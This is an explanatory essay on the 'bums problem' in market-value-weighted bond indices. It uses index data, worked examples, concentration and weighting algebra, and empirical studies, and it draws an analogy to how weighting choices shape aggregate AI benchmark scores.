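# The "bums problem" in bond indices and whether aggregate AI benchmark scores share it

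## What the "bums problem" is and how bond index weights are set

Most bond indices weight each borrower by the market value of its debt, so the largest debtors get the most weight. Laurence Siegel, in *Benchmarks and Investment Management* (2003), named this the "bums problem". The scores that rank AI systems are also weighted averages, and the tasks with the most test questions, or the most users, may dominate them in the same way.

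### Bonds, ratings and indices

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The issuer, usually a government or a company, borrows money, pays interest (the coupon) and repays the face value on a set date. Dealers quote the bond's market price per 100 of face value, so at a price of 70, an investor pays 70 cents for each dollar the issuer has promised to repay. Prices fall when investors begin to doubt that the issuer will pay. They also fall when interest rates rise, because investors won't pay full price for an old bond with a 1% coupon when new ones offer 3%.

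A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely an issuer is to pay its debts. S&P's scale runs down from AAA through AA, A and BBB, and Moody's has a parallel scale. Bonds rated BBB- or higher (Baa3 or higher at Moody's) are investment grade, and bonds rated lower are called high-yield or junk.

A bond index is a list of bonds with a weight for each, which a provider uses to calculate the list's average return. An index fund buys the listed bonds in the listed proportions or, since many of them hardly trade, a sample that should behave like the full list. The fund tries to keep its tracking error, the gap between its own return and the index's, close to zero. The index also constrains managers who pick their own bonds, because clients judge them against it and often limit how far their returns may differ from it. In *Tied to the market* (2003), Saskia Scholtes quotes Nigel Sillis, then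 head of credit research at Baring Asset Management, as saying that a manager who leaves out a borrower with 5% of the index may use up the whole permitted gap on that one decision.

### How a provider sets the weights

Siegel took his main example from an index of government bonds that Citigroup published at the time. FTSE Russell, the index business of the London Stock Exchange Group, runs it today as the FTSE World Government Bond Index, or WGBI. The formula in FTSE Russell's *FTSE Fixed Income Index Guide* (2025) takes each bond's price, adds the interest that has built up since the last coupon, and multiplies by the face value outstanding. A bond's weight is its share of the total:

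$$w_i = \frac{(P_i + A_i)\,N_i}{\sum_j (P_j + A_j)\,N_j}$$

Here $P$ is the price, $A$ the accrued interest and $N$ the amount outstanding, with everything converted into one currency. A country's weight is the sum of its bonds' weights, so it can rise because the country borrows more, its bonds rise in price, or its currency strengthens.

The figures in *FTSE World Government Bond Index 2026 Q2 Performance report* (Urino and Marshall, 2026) show the effect of price. At the end of June 2026, Japan's bonds in the index had a face value of $3,489 billion and a market value of $2,870 billion, or about 82 cents on the dollar. China's had a face value of $3,907 billion and a market value of $4,099 billion, or about 105 cents. The Japanese discount has more to do with interest rates than with fear of default. The bonds carry an average coupon of 1.29%, while their market yield is 2.60%.

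The list of bonds changes once a month. FTSE Russell sets a fixing date at least four business days before the month ends, decides on that date which bonds qualify, and publishes a preliminary list on the next US business day so that funds have time to trade. The new list holds for the whole following month, and FTSE Russell calculates returns using market values at the start of that month. Bloomberg's *US Treasury 7-10 Year Index* (2023) describes much the same calendar. Bloomberg measures returns on one set of bonds, which it resets at each month-end, and keeps a second, forward-looking set.

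Credit ratings affect only whether a government's bonds are in the index. Bonds can join the WGBI if the market is large enough (at least $50 billion, €40 billion and ¥5 trillion of eligible debt), open enough to foreign investors, and rated at least A- by S&P and A3 by Moody's. They leave on credit grounds only when both agencies rate them below investment grade. The weighting formula doesn't include the borrower's ability to pay, so a downgrade that leaves the bonds in the index can reduce their weight only by lowering their price. Robin Marshall reports in *When bigger isn't better* (FTSE Russell, 2026) that the share of the WGBI with the top rating fell from over 85% in early 2000 to 11% in April 2026, partly because governments lost their AAA ratings and partly because new countries joined.

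Bond indices took market-value weighting from the stock market. Standard Securities Corporation, the forerunner of Standard & Poor's, built the first share index weighted by market value in 1923, with 223 securities, and the method was normal by the time anyone wanted a serious bond index. According to IPE, a publication for institutional investors, the investment bank Kuhn, Loeb & Co. created the first total-return bond indices (price changes plus interest) in 1973. Lehman Brothers, Barclays and Bloomberg have owned them since. Art Lipson and John Roundtree, who developed the indices, argued that market-value weights were easy to explain and conform to, and the bond managers they consulted agreed.

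Scholtes points out that investors take the largest companies in a share index to be the most successful and the most actively traded, while the largest companies in a corporate bond index are simply the most indebted. A share price has no ceiling, so a company's market value can grow many times over without it issuing new shares. A bond repays only its face value, which keeps its price from climbing very far above 100. Differences in the market value of companies' bonds therefore come mostly from how much each company has borrowed.

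### Siegel's argument

Siegel directed investment policy research at the Ford Foundation, which had to choose indices for its own money. He defines the bums problem as the fact that the biggest debtors, whether companies, countries or others, have the largest weights in a bond index. When a borrower issues new debt, a fund that tracks the index has to buy it in proportion to its size or accept tracking error, even if the issue is enormous and the borrower only just meets the quality threshold. He suggests that such bonds would seem the most likely to be downgraded or to default. He concludes that the index is unlikely to be mean-variance efficient, which means that some other mix of the same bonds probably offers a better expected return for the same risk.

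Siegel thought corporate bonds showed the problem best but used government bonds because the data were easier to get. On 20 February 2003, Japan made up 35.1% of the non-US part of the Citigroup index, after what he describes as a 13-year bear market with several recessions. Italy was next, at 12.1%. Holding the index looked to him like a bet on "whatever country has most profoundly mismanaged its public finances". The table compares his figures with those for 30 June 2026. The middle column gives the WGBI weights recalculated without the United States, to match his.

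| Country | Share of non-US part, February 2003 | Share of non-US part, June 2026 | Share of whole index, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | – | – | 41.3% |
| China | – | 19.8% | 11.6% |
| Japan | 35.1% | 13.8% | 8.1% |
| France | 10.2% | 11.0% | 6.4% |
| Italy | 12.1% | 10.1% | 5.9% |
| United Kingdom | 8.0% | 9.0% | 5.3% |
| Germany | 11.3% | 8.8% | 5.2% |
| Spain | 4.6% | 6.5% | 3.8% |

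Japan's share has fallen by more than half. Marshall calls the Japanese government "increasingly indebted" and attributes the fall in its weight since a peak in 2012 largely to the weak yen. The addition of Chinese bonds, which FTSE Russell phased in over 36 months from November 2021, explains only part of the fall, since Japan still has only about 17% of what remains when China is excluded as well. FTSE Russell also subtracts the Bank of Japan's holdings when it measures the size of Japanese issues. A country's weight is therefore a rather noisy measure of how indebted it is, even though debt is the main input.

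Siegel supports his case in this chapter with reasoning and one illustration. He does not test whether heavily weighted borrowers later do worse, and he mentions a counterexample. Italy's weight was large relative to its economy in the 1960s, but its lenders later earned high returns as yields fell in the run-up to the euro. Siegel did not want to abolish the index, which he still considered a sensible benchmark for judging managers.

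The same chapter describes a separate "duration problem". The index's sensitivity to interest rates depends on the repayment dates that borrowers prefer, which may not suit a particular investor.

### A worked example

Suppose an index covers three firms. Firm A owes $60 billion and has $80 billion in assets, B owes $30 billion and has $100 billion in assets, and C owes $10 billion and has $100 billion in assets. All their bonds initially trade at face value.

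| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight by debt | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| Weight by assets | 28.6% | 35.7% | 35.7% |
| Weight by debt after A borrows 40 billion more | 71.4% | 21.4% | 7.1% |
| Weight by market value after A's bonds then fall to 70 | 63.6% | 27.3% | 9.1% |

A has the fewest assets and the most debt, and it makes up 60% of the index. When it borrows another 40 billion, its weight rises to 100/140, or 71.4%. The weights of B and C shrink, although they have done nothing. An index fund with $1 billion held $600 million of A's bonds and now needs $714 million, so it sells some of its B and C bonds and lends the proceeds to A.

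Now say that A used the new money to cover losses. It owes 100 billion against assets of 80 billion, and its bonds drop to 70. Their market value is 70 billion in an index worth 110 billion, which brings A's weight down to 63.6%. The fund does not need to trade, because its holding of A has already shrunk from $714 million to $500 million, which is 63.6% of the $786 million it has left. Market-value weighting cuts the weight of a borrower in trouble only through a loss that the fund has already taken, in this case 21.4% of its money, so the cut does not protect investors.

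A fund that weighted the three firms by assets would have lost 8.6%. Asset weighting is a simple case of fundamental weighting, which replaces debt with a measure of economic size, such as sales, assets or, for countries, gross domestic product (GDP). Borrowing can still affect these weights. If A had kept the 40 billion as cash, its assets would have risen to 120 billion and its weight to 37.5%.

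### Three claims in one phrase

"The bums problem" combines three claims: that a few constituents (the items an index averages, such as bonds or borrowers) hold most of the weight, that the heavy constituents are worse than the light ones, and that a constituent can raise its own weight. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

The WGBI covered 27 countries in June 2026, but the United States, China and Japan made up 61% of it. Its effective number, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights, was about 4.8, so it was as concentrated as an index of about 4.8 equally weighted countries. Lehman's broad US index had roughly 875 issuers in 2003, and Scholtes reports that no company exceeded about 1.93% of it. Single borrowers were larger in narrower markets. The carmaker Fiat was about 12% of European high-yield bonds,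 and Argentina was 23% of JPMorgan's emerging-market index six months before it defaulted in December 2001. Several banks responded with indices that cap each borrower, often at around 2%. Such a cap limits concentration, but it doesn't ensure that the borrowers at the cap are creditworthy.

Judging whether the heavy constituents are worse requires a measure of quality that is independent of weight. If A in the example had assets of 600 billion instead of 80, its debt of 60 billion would be modest and its 60% weight would not be a concern. Analysts therefore usually compare debt with capacity to pay. In a 2026 article that uses the phrase "bums problem", Marshall compares each country's WGBI weight in January 2026 with the weight it would have by GDP, adjusted for differences in the cost of living. The United States has 41.8% by debt and 25.6% by GDP, Japan 8.8% and 5.7%, and Italy 6.2% and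 3.2%. China's weight is lower by debt, at 10.7%, than by GDP, at 33.4%. These gaps show which countries have borrowed heavily for the size of their economies. Only the record of defaults and returns can show whether lenders to those countries then fare worse.

Bond indices are unusual because a borrower can increase its own weight. A went from 60% to 71.4% by borrowing more, whereas a company in a share index cannot simply decide to be worth more. Marshall concludes that a passive investor in such a bond index is not taking a neutral view, since exposure to a borrower grows as the borrower issues more. The borrower still has to find lenders and keep its rating above the threshold, and a falling bond price or currency can undo the gain, as Japan's weight shows. The borrower's motive also matters. A finance ministry normally issues bonds because it needs the money, and a larger share of the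 index is a by-product.

### Benchmarks and composite scores in AI

Siegel explains in his preface that the word "benchmark" comes from surveying, where it meant a plaque set into rock or soil to record an exact position. Investors use it for an index that serves as a standard of comparison. AI researchers use it for a standard test made up of a fixed collection of tasks and a rule for marking the answers. Each question or task is a test item, such as a multiple-choice question about law, a faulty program to repair, or a dangerous request that the system should refuse. A composite score combines the results on several items, tasks or benchmarks into one number, and whoever builds it has to choose the weights, even if only by default. For example, an AI model might correctly answer 90% of a benchmark's 900 arithmetic items and 50% of its 100 law items. Item-count weighting pools all the items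 and gives the model 86%. Equal-category weighting averages the two subject scores and gives it 70%. Deployment weighting matches the weights to real use, so if four out of five user requests were about law, the model would score 58%.

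## What theory says about averages weighted by size

Because bond indices and composite scores are both weighted averages, the same algebra applies to both.

### Measuring concentration

Economists measure concentration by adding up the squared weights. They call the sum the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and use it to judge whether a few firms dominate an industry. With $n$ constituents, it runs from $1/n$, when all the weights are equal, to 1, when a single constituent has all the weight. The effective number, already used for the WGBI, is its inverse:

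$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the worked example, firms A, B and C began with 60%, 30% and 10% of the index. The squared weights are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Their sum is 0.46, and its inverse, 2.17, is the effective number. The index is therefore only slightly less concentrated than an index of two equal borrowers. When A borrows another $40 billion, the effective number drops to 1.78. Weighting by assets would bring it to 2.97, close to the maximum of three.

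Goldberg, Madhavan and colleagues (2023) apply the measure to share indices in *Is Index Concentration an Inevitable Consequence of Market-Capitalization Weighting?* and call it "breadth". They prefer it to the combined weight of the top five companies, which doesn't show how weight is distributed among the rest. The S&P 500's breadth fell from 141.5 to 67.5 in the five years to the end of 2021.

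The effective number also determines how well random errors cancel. If each constituent's error is independent and has the same standard deviation $\sigma$ (its typical size), the error of the weighted average is $\sigma/\sqrt{N_{\text{eff}}}$. Suppose three tests each measure an AI model's ability with an error of 6 points. Their plain average has an error of about 3.5 points, and an average weighted 60/30/10 has an error of about 4.1. Concentration therefore makes the average somewhat less precise even when it doesn't bias it.

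### When concentration distorts an average

Let $q_i$ be the quality of constituent $i$, on any scale that doesn't depend on its weight, and let $\bar q$ be the plain mean. The weighted mean differs from the plain mean by $n$ times the covariance of weight and quality:

$$\sum_i w_i q_i - \bar q = n\,\mathrm{Cov}(w, q)$$

The covariance is positive if heavy constituents tend to be better than light ones and negative if they tend to be worse. The equation holds because the weights add up to 1, which makes the average weight $1/n$. The right-hand side is therefore $\sum_i (w_i - 1/n)(q_i - \bar q)$, which multiplies out to the left-hand side.

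The table applies the identity to the 60/30/10 index, with three invented sets of quality scores out of 100.

| Quality of A, B and C | Plain mean | Weighted mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 70, 90 | 70 | 60 | −10 |
| 65, 100, 60 | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| 90, 70, 50 | 70 | 80 | +10 |

All three rows have the same effective number, 2.17, but the average falls only in the row where the borrower with the largest weight is the worst. Concentration alone therefore does not lower the average, and a bums problem exists only if weight and quality are negatively related.

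Concentration does limit how large the gap can be. Writing $r$ for the correlation between weight and quality and $s_q$ for the standard deviation of quality, the identity becomes

$$\sum_i w_i q_i - \bar q = r\, s_q \sqrt{\frac{n}{N_{\text{eff}}} - 1}$$

For the three firms, the square root is 0.62, so the weighting can move the average by at most 0.62 standard deviations of quality. For an index of 500 companies with an effective number of 67.5, the limit is about 2.5 standard deviations. Unequal weights allow a large distortion, but its size depends on the correlation.

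The plain mean is a convenient reference, but few investors would lend as much to Luxembourg as to the United States. A similar identity holds for any other reference weights $v_i$, such as shares of GDP, with the gap now equal to the covariance between quality and the ratio $w_i/v_i$, calculated with the weights $v_i$. When $w_i$ is a country's share of debt and $v_i$ its share of GDP, that ratio is the country's debt-to-GDP ratio divided by the group's. Siegel's argument can therefore be tested as the claim that countries with a lot of debt relative to GDP are worse borrowers.

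To look for a bums problem in an AI benchmark, $q$ has to measure the items themselves, for example by the share that have a wrong answer in the marking key. The model in the earlier example got 86% with item-count weighting and 70% with equal-category weighting because it is better at arithmetic, the subject with more items. The difference does not show that the arithmetic items are bad. Suppose three tasks have 600, 300 and 100 items, and 12%, 4% and 2% of those items are faulty. The average fault rate across tasks is 6%, but 8.6% of the pooled items are faulty. If the largest task had the 2% rate and the smallest the 12% rate, only 3.6% of the pooled items would be faulty.

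### Nominal and effective weights

So far the weights have been nominal weights, the ones in the scoring rule. They can differ greatly from effective weights, which are the constituents' shares of the differences in the final score. Suppose a composite score gives 50% each to two uncorrelated benchmarks. Most models have nearly solved one of them, and their scores on it have a standard deviation of 2 points. On the other benchmark the standard deviation is 20 points. When constituents are uncorrelated, the effective weight of constituent $i$ is

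$$S_i = \frac{w_i^2\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j w_j^2\sigma_j^2}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of its scores across models. The nearly solved benchmark contributes $0.5^2 \times 2^2 = 1$ to the variance of the total, and the other contributes $0.5^2 \times 20^2 = 100$. Their effective weights are about 1% and 99%. Anyone who ranks models by this total is ranking them almost entirely by one benchmark, although the scoring rule treats the two equally. Equalising their influence would take nominal weights of about 91% and 9%, which would also magnify differences of a point or two that may be noise.

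Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, checked six well-known composite indicators for this kind of mismatch. They begin with a dean who rates staff by the plain average of publications, teaching and administration. If publications have a variance of 7 and the other two have variances of 1, with no correlation between them, publications account for 78% of the differences in the total and the others for 11% each. (The paper prints 1.6% for each of the others, which must be a slip, since the shares of uncorrelated parts add up to 100%.)

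Correlation has a similar effect. If the dean rescaled all three measures to the same variance, but teaching and administration had a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, the final rating would share 66% of its variance with teaching, 66% with administration and 23% with publications. These shares add up to more than 100% because teaching and administration partly measure the same thing. Two similar coding benchmarks would dominate a third, unrelated one in the same way.

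The indicators in use had both kinds of problem. The United Nations gave the four components of the 2009 Human Development Index nominal weights from 11% to 33%. Holding any one of them constant would have removed 78% to 84% of the variance in the index, because countries with long life expectancy also tend to have high incomes and good schools. Paruolo and colleagues call these weights "little more than cosmetic". The Sustainable Society Index gave two of its five components the same weight, 2/7 each. Holding one constant would have removed about two-thirds of the variance, and holding the other constant would have removed less than a tenth, because some of the components were negatively correlated.

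They also looked for nominal weights that would give each component the importance the designers had stated. They tried this on five of the indicators and found such weights only for the Sustainable Society Index. The other four would have needed negative weights for some components, so a better result on those components would lower the total. Designers therefore can't always get the balance they want by adjusting the weights.

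Effective weights matter for bonds too, because a small but volatile holding can account for most of a portfolio's ups and downs. De Jong and Wu (2013), in *Fundamental indexation for bond markets*, describe "risk parity" indices, which weight holdings so that each contributes equally to risk.

### Why changing the weights often changes little

A long line of results in psychology and statistics also suggests that the choice of weights hardly matters. The statistician Samuel Wilks published the basic theorem in 1938, in *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables*. If two composites combine the same variables with different weights, and the variables are numerous and positively correlated, the composites will usually be very highly correlated with each other. *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) concludes that an employer who picks applicants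 from the top of a list will get almost the same order under any reasonable weights.

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, gives two conditions for Wilks's result. A higher value of every variable must count in favour, and the variables must be positively correlated with one another. Wainer also argued that equal weights predict an outcome almost as well as the best weights. For $k$ uncorrelated predictors whose best weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, he calculated that using 0.5 for all of them would lose less than $k/96$ of the variance. The expected loss is in fact $k/48$, because a uniform distribution of that width has a variance of 1/48.

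Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, found a more serious limitation. Wainer's theorem covers at most three uncorrelated predictors, because four or more with weights as large as the theorem assumes would explain more than 100% of the variance in the outcome.

Practical evidence supports equal weights better than that theorem does. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes reports on graduate students at the University of Oregon, whose teachers rated them some years after admission. An equally weighted sum of test score, undergraduate grades and college selectivity had a correlation of 0.48 with those ratings. Weights fitted to part of the data and tested on the rest reached only 0.38, because they reflected chance patterns in the sample. The admissions committee's judgements reached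 0.19. Dawes stresses that equal weighting works only because people who know the subject have already chosen relevant variables and know whether each one should raise or lower the prediction.

Rozeboom also worked out how closely a weighted composite should follow the plain average of the same parts. If the parts are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the squared correlation between the two is

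$$\rho^2 = \frac{1}{1+v^2}$$

where $v$ is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. A little algebra shows that this equals $N_{\text{eff}}/n$, so the effective number turns up here as well. When the parts are positively correlated, $v^2$ shrinks by a factor that depends on how consistent they are with one another. The table gives the result for three parts weighted 60/30/10.

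| Correlation between the parts | Correlation between weighted and plain averages |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 0.93 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 |

If AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, changing the weights should leave most of the ranking intact. Even with a correlation of 0.98, closely matched models can swap places, which matters if readers only look at the top of the list. The scores themselves can also change, as the 86% and 70% for the same model show.

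These results apply to weights chosen more or less at random. Rozeboom warns that the agreement can be much worse if the weights favour one cluster of related parts over another. Suppose a composite has five coding tests and five law tests, with correlations of 0.8 within each subject and 0.1 between subjects. If the coding tests get 90% of the weight, the composite has a correlation of only 0.82 with the plain average. If the same weights were assigned to the ten tests at random, the expected correlation would be about 0.96. Weighting by item count is likely to favour one cluster, because a subject with many items gains weight as a block.

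Some AI scores may not meet Wilks's conditions. An item with a wrong answer in its marking key penalizes models that know the subject. Safety tests may also conflict. A model that refuses dangerous requests more often may also refuse harmless ones more often, and a composite of the two refusal tests would then depend heavily on the weights.

### What a bond index is for

Nobody can work out the right weights for an average without first deciding what the average is for. Investors were arguing about how to weight bond indices long before AI benchmarks existed.

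The theoretical case for market-value weighting comes from the capital asset pricing model (CAPM), which the economist William Sharpe published in 1964. It assumes that investors agree on the expected return and risk of every asset, care about nothing else, and can all borrow and lend at the same riskless rate. They would then all want the same mix of risky assets, and a cautious investor would hold less of the mix and more of the riskless asset. Somebody has to own every asset, so the mix that everybody wants must be the market, with each asset in proportion to its market value. If investors wanted less of an asset than there was, its price would fall until they were willing to hold it all. The market portfolio is therefore mean-variance efficient, meaning that no other portfolio has a higher expected return for the same risk.

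Market-value weights also have a practical advantage, because a fund that uses them hardly needs to trade when prices move. Goldberg and colleagues report that the first index fund, which served the pension plan of the luggage maker Samsonite, began with equal weights and switched to the S&P 500 because equal weighting required so much trading.

Siegel accepts the theory as a reason for market-value weights in shares but calls it "much more tenuous" for bonds. The CAPM concerns the portfolio of all risky assets, and some people have stretched it to claim that the bond part of that portfolio must be the best mix of bonds. Siegel replies that this could hold only if the bonds represented real wealth. One company's debt may be another's asset, so adding up all the bonds can count the same wealth twice. Economists also disagree about whether government bonds are wealth, because taxpayers owe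 the money. No single mix of bonds suits every investor either, because of the duration problem. Another gap in the argument is that part of an efficient portfolio need not be efficient when held alone, since some of its bonds may be there mainly to offset the risks of the shares.

Tests can't easily settle whether the market portfolio is efficient because, as the economist Richard Roll pointed out in 1977, nobody can observe the portfolio of all assets. An index that turns out to be inefficient may simply be a poor stand-in for that portfolio. De Jong and Wu acknowledge that this applies to their own tests, which compare weighting schemes only within existing lists of bonds.

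A separate complaint from critics of market-value weighting is that, when prices are noisy, it puts too much money in overpriced companies. Suppose two companies are each really worth 100, but the market prices one at 120 and the other at 80. Market-value weighting puts 60% of an investor's money in the overpriced company and 40% in the underpriced one. When both prices return to 100, this investor breaks even, while one who had put half in each gains 4.2%. The investment firm Research Affiliates used this reasoning to promote fundamental weighting, first for shares and later for bonds.

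André Perold objected in 2007 that the example depends on knowing the true values. An investor who sees only prices can't tell whether the company at 120 is overpriced and worth 100 or underpriced and worth 140. If errors in both directions are equally likely at any given price, a large market value doesn't indicate that a company is overpriced, and weighting by market value doesn't lower returns on average. Fundamental weighting then helps only if sales or assets contain information about value that the price lacks, which has to be shown separately for each market.

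De Jong and Wu tried to separate the two complaints for corporate bonds. A fundamentally weighted fund rebalances regularly, selling bonds that have risen and buying bonds that have fallen. If fundamental weighting did better because pricing errors were later corrected, rebalancing more often should have increased its advantage. When they reset the weights every quarter or every month instead of once a year, the advantage shrank. They conclude that the bums problem matters more than price noise for bonds. The test covers only March 2008 to December 2012, when banks were the largest borrowers and were in crisis. It could also miss pricing errors that take years to correct.

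The Harvard economist Jeffrey Frankel, in *The battle of the bond benchmarks* (2013), defends market-value weighting on different grounds. He was responding to large investors, including the bond manager PIMCO and Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that had begun to move towards GDP weights. Frankel thinks a benchmark should represent what investors as a group hold, or, as he puts it in a longer version for Project Syndicate, the views of "the median investor dollar". People can then use it as a default portfolio, a standard for judging managers, a gauge of the market's appetite for risk, or a starting point for a deliberate bet. An investor who thinks the market underestimates the danger of high debt can buy fewer bonds from heavily indebted countries, but Frankel wants that investor to recognise the decision as a bet, and writes that a GDP-weighted index "should not be mistaken for a neutral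 benchmark".

He argues that prices should already account for the bums problem. In a market that works well, a heavily indebted country pays a higher interest rate, which compensates lenders for the risk. He concedes that this failed between 2003 and 2007, when several European countries with large foreign-currency debts paid too little interest. De Jong and Wu suggest that indexing itself may weaken this mechanism, because funds that track an index buy new bonds almost automatically, whatever the borrower's condition. The disagreement is therefore about how well prices reflect the risk of high debt when many buyers ignore it.

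Frankel also points out that investors can't all use GDP weights at once, because market-value weights are the only ones they can all hold together. In the three-firm example, C has 35.7% of the assets but only 10% of the debt. If every investor weighted by assets, they would try to put 35.7% of their money into C's bonds, bidding up the price and letting C borrow very cheaply. Frankel fears that this would set off credit booms in countries with little debt, such as Russia, whose government then owed less than 7% of GDP.

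For much the same reason, Siegel keeps market-value weighting for indices used to judge managers. Together, the managers who invest in a market own all of it, so before fees their average return, weighted by the money they manage, equals the return of the market-value index. Active management is therefore a zero-sum game, in which one manager can beat the index only if another trails it. With any other weights, all the managers could beat the index in the same year, and beating it would be weak evidence of skill.

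### Carrying the comparison over to AI

In the comparison with AI, the constituents can be either test items or deployed models, meaning models that people use. The table lists what corresponds to each part of a bond index.

| Bond index | Benchmark weighted by item count | Score weighted by users |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower (issuer) | Task or subject that supplies the items | AI model, or the company that runs it |
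| Amount of debt | Number of items | Number of users or requests |
| Ability to repay | Whether the items are correct and test the intended skill | How well or how safely the model behaves |
| Price | Nothing | Nothing direct, though users can leave |
| Investor | Reader who relies on the score | Reader who relies on the score, and the people exposed to the model |
| Default | Score that misleads the reader | Harm or failure in use |

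The most important difference is that benchmark tasks have no market price. When A's bonds fell to 70 in the worked example, A's weight fell from 71.4% to 63.6% because buyers had noticed that it was in trouble. Suppose a benchmark has 140 items, 100 of them from one task, and 30 of those 100 are faulty. The task keeps 71.4% of the weight until somebody finds and deletes the 30 items, which lowers it to 63.6%. No trader profits from finding them, so the correction depends on researchers who are willing to check. Once the faulty items are out, though, researchers can recalculate every past score, whereas the bond fund can't get back the money it lost when the price fell.

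Benchmark items have no price, so weighting by item count also lacks the two main defences of market-value weighting. In the CAPM, trading moves prices until investors are willing to hold every asset in proportion to its market value. No comparable process makes the number of arithmetic questions match the importance of arithmetic. The number usually depends more on how easily the benchmark's builders could write or collect the questions. Frankel's argument that the index represents what investors hold doesn't apply either, because nobody holds a benchmark as a portfolio. If the results for each task are public, a reader who dislikes the weights can recalculate the score at no financial risk. Adding 1,000 items to a task doesn't oblige anyone to buy anything, and models aren't in a zero-sum game against the score, since all of them can improve at once.

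Weighting by users comes closer to Frankel's idea of a benchmark, because it describes what people encounter. Market share can also work a little like a price. If a model gets worse, some users may switch to another, and its weight will fall. But users also choose models for cost, habit and convenience, and they may never see a failure that harms somebody else. A model can therefore keep a large weight after its safety has declined.

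## What bond market records show about the largest debtors

Whether heavy borrowers are worse credit risks than light ones is an empirical question. Researchers have studied it using company accounts, the returns of competing indices, and records of downgrades and defaults. The evidence for a bums problem is fairly good among high-yield companies and weak or mixed elsewhere.

### Whether heavier companies are deeper in debt

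The most direct comparison of index weight with debt is *Corporate leverage and representation in a major bond index* (2018), from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. The paper matches company accounts to the issuers in Bank of America Merrill Lynch's global corporate bond index. It then uses a regression to estimate how a company's weight changes with its debt or its total assets while the other stays fixed. A 1% increase in debt is associated with a 0.025 percentage point increase in weight, compared with 0.005 percentage points for a 1% increase in total assets. Companies with larger weights also have significantly higher leverage, meaning more debt relative to their size.

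Debt and index weight are linked partly by construction, because the bonds that determine a company's weight are also part of its debt. Debt would therefore predict weight even if every company in the index were equally sound. The BIS warns that some issuers are missing from the data, which could bias the result if their leverage is unusual.

The effect sizes can't be right as printed. If a company's bonds grow by 1% and nothing else changes, its index weight rises by about 1% of its previous value, so only a company that already made up 2.5% of the index could gain 0.025 percentage points. With as few as 200 companies in the sample, the average weight would be 0.5%. Most likely, 0.025 is the gain per unit of the logarithm of debt, so 1% more debt goes with a gain of about 0.00025 percentage points. That would not affect the comparison between debt and assets.

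If both variables are logarithms in the same regression, a little algebra gives a different view of the result. With $D$ for debt and $A$ for assets,

$$0.025\ln D + 0.005\ln A = 0.025\ln\frac{D}{A} + 0.030\ln A$$

The heaviest companies are heavy mainly because they are big. Among companies of the same size, weight rises with leverage (debt per dollar of assets), as Siegel's argument requires. But weight also rises with size among companies with the same leverage, and size varies much more than leverage does. By this formula, a company with a hundred times the assets of another has about 0.14 points more weight, while one with five times the leverage has 0.04 points more.

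Morningstar, which rates investment funds, defends market-value weighting with Goldman Sachs estimates of debt as a multiple of EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, a rough measure of the cash a business generates). From 2007 to 2017, the median for the ten largest US corporate issuers was slightly below 3.0, against slightly above 2.5 for all listed issuers. Morningstar calls the two "on par", although the large issuers' median was up to a fifth higher. A median of ten companies also doesn't show how indebted the worst of them were, and one or two very bad borrowers could be enough to hurt an index fund.

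Morningstar's example is the pharmacy chain CVS Health, which had more than $65 billion of debt to repay over the following 30 years and annual revenue of $184 billion. The company kept only 3% of its revenue as profit, so although its debt was well below one year's revenue, it equalled roughly twelve years' profits. Leverage is only a rough guide to default, because a water company whose customers can't switch supplier can carry debts that would bankrupt a fashion chain.

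### Returns from 1997 to 2009

The best-known test of returns is *Valuation-Indifferent Weighting for Bonds* (Arnott, Hsu and colleagues, 2010), which compared fundamentally weighted portfolios with published market-value indices from 1997 to 2009. The fundamentally weighted portfolios earned 2.60 percentage points a year more among high-yield bonds, 0.42 more among investment-grade corporate bonds and 1.43 more among emerging-market bonds. The test used past data, and its authors worked at Research Affiliates, which earns fees from funds that use its fundamental indices.

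Thirteen years is a short period for this comparison. Statisticians divide an average gap by its standard error to get a t-statistic, and usually want a value of about 2 before they rule out luck. If the years are independent, the high-yield gap exceeds that value when the yearly difference between the two portfolios has a standard deviation below about 4.7 points. The limit is about 2.6 points for the emerging-market gap and 0.76 points for the investment-grade gap. To stay below 0.76 points, the returns of the two investment-grade portfolios would have to rise and fall almost together.

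Arnott and colleagues also report returns for portfolios weighted by face value, which makes it possible to separate the effect of price from the effect of debt. Weighting by face value instead of market value removes price from the weights but keeps the amount borrowed. Weighting by fundamentals then replaces the amount borrowed with economic size. The last two columns of the table are subtractions, and Arnott and colleagues do not offer the interpretation that follows.

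| Annual return, % | Market value | Face value | Fundamentals | Change from removing price | Change from removing debt size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-yield | 7.06 | 7.72 | 8.79 | +0.66 | +1.07 |
| Investment-grade | 6.52 | 6.68 | 6.76 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Emerging markets | 11.06 | 13.74 | 12.07 | +2.68 | −1.67 |

Only the last column bears on the bums problem. Among high-yield companies, ignoring how much each one had borrowed raised the return by more than a percentage point a year, as Siegel would expect. Among investment-grade companies it added 0.08 points, which a small difference in fund fees could cancel. In emerging markets it reduced the return by 1.67 points, so lenders earned more by weighting countries by debt than by economic size. The face-value portfolio was more volatile than the fundamental one, so some of its extra return may have been payment for risk. That would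 fit Frankel's view that heavily indebted countries compensate their lenders through higher interest rates.

In emerging markets, weighting bonds by face value instead of market value produced a large gain because the portfolio held more bonds from countries in trouble. Those bonds were cheap, and the portfolio profited when they recovered. The size of each country's debt had little to do with the gain, and a different run of crises could have produced a loss.

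In this table, the fundamental portfolios lead by 1.73 points for high-yield bonds and 0.24 for investment-grade, compared with 2.60 and 0.42 against the published indices. The rest of the lead over the published indices presumably comes from differences in which bonds the portfolios contained, not from how Arnott and colleagues weighted them. De Jong and Wu's later test of corporate bonds also favours fundamental weights, but it uses data from the years around the banking crisis.

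### Downgrades and defaults

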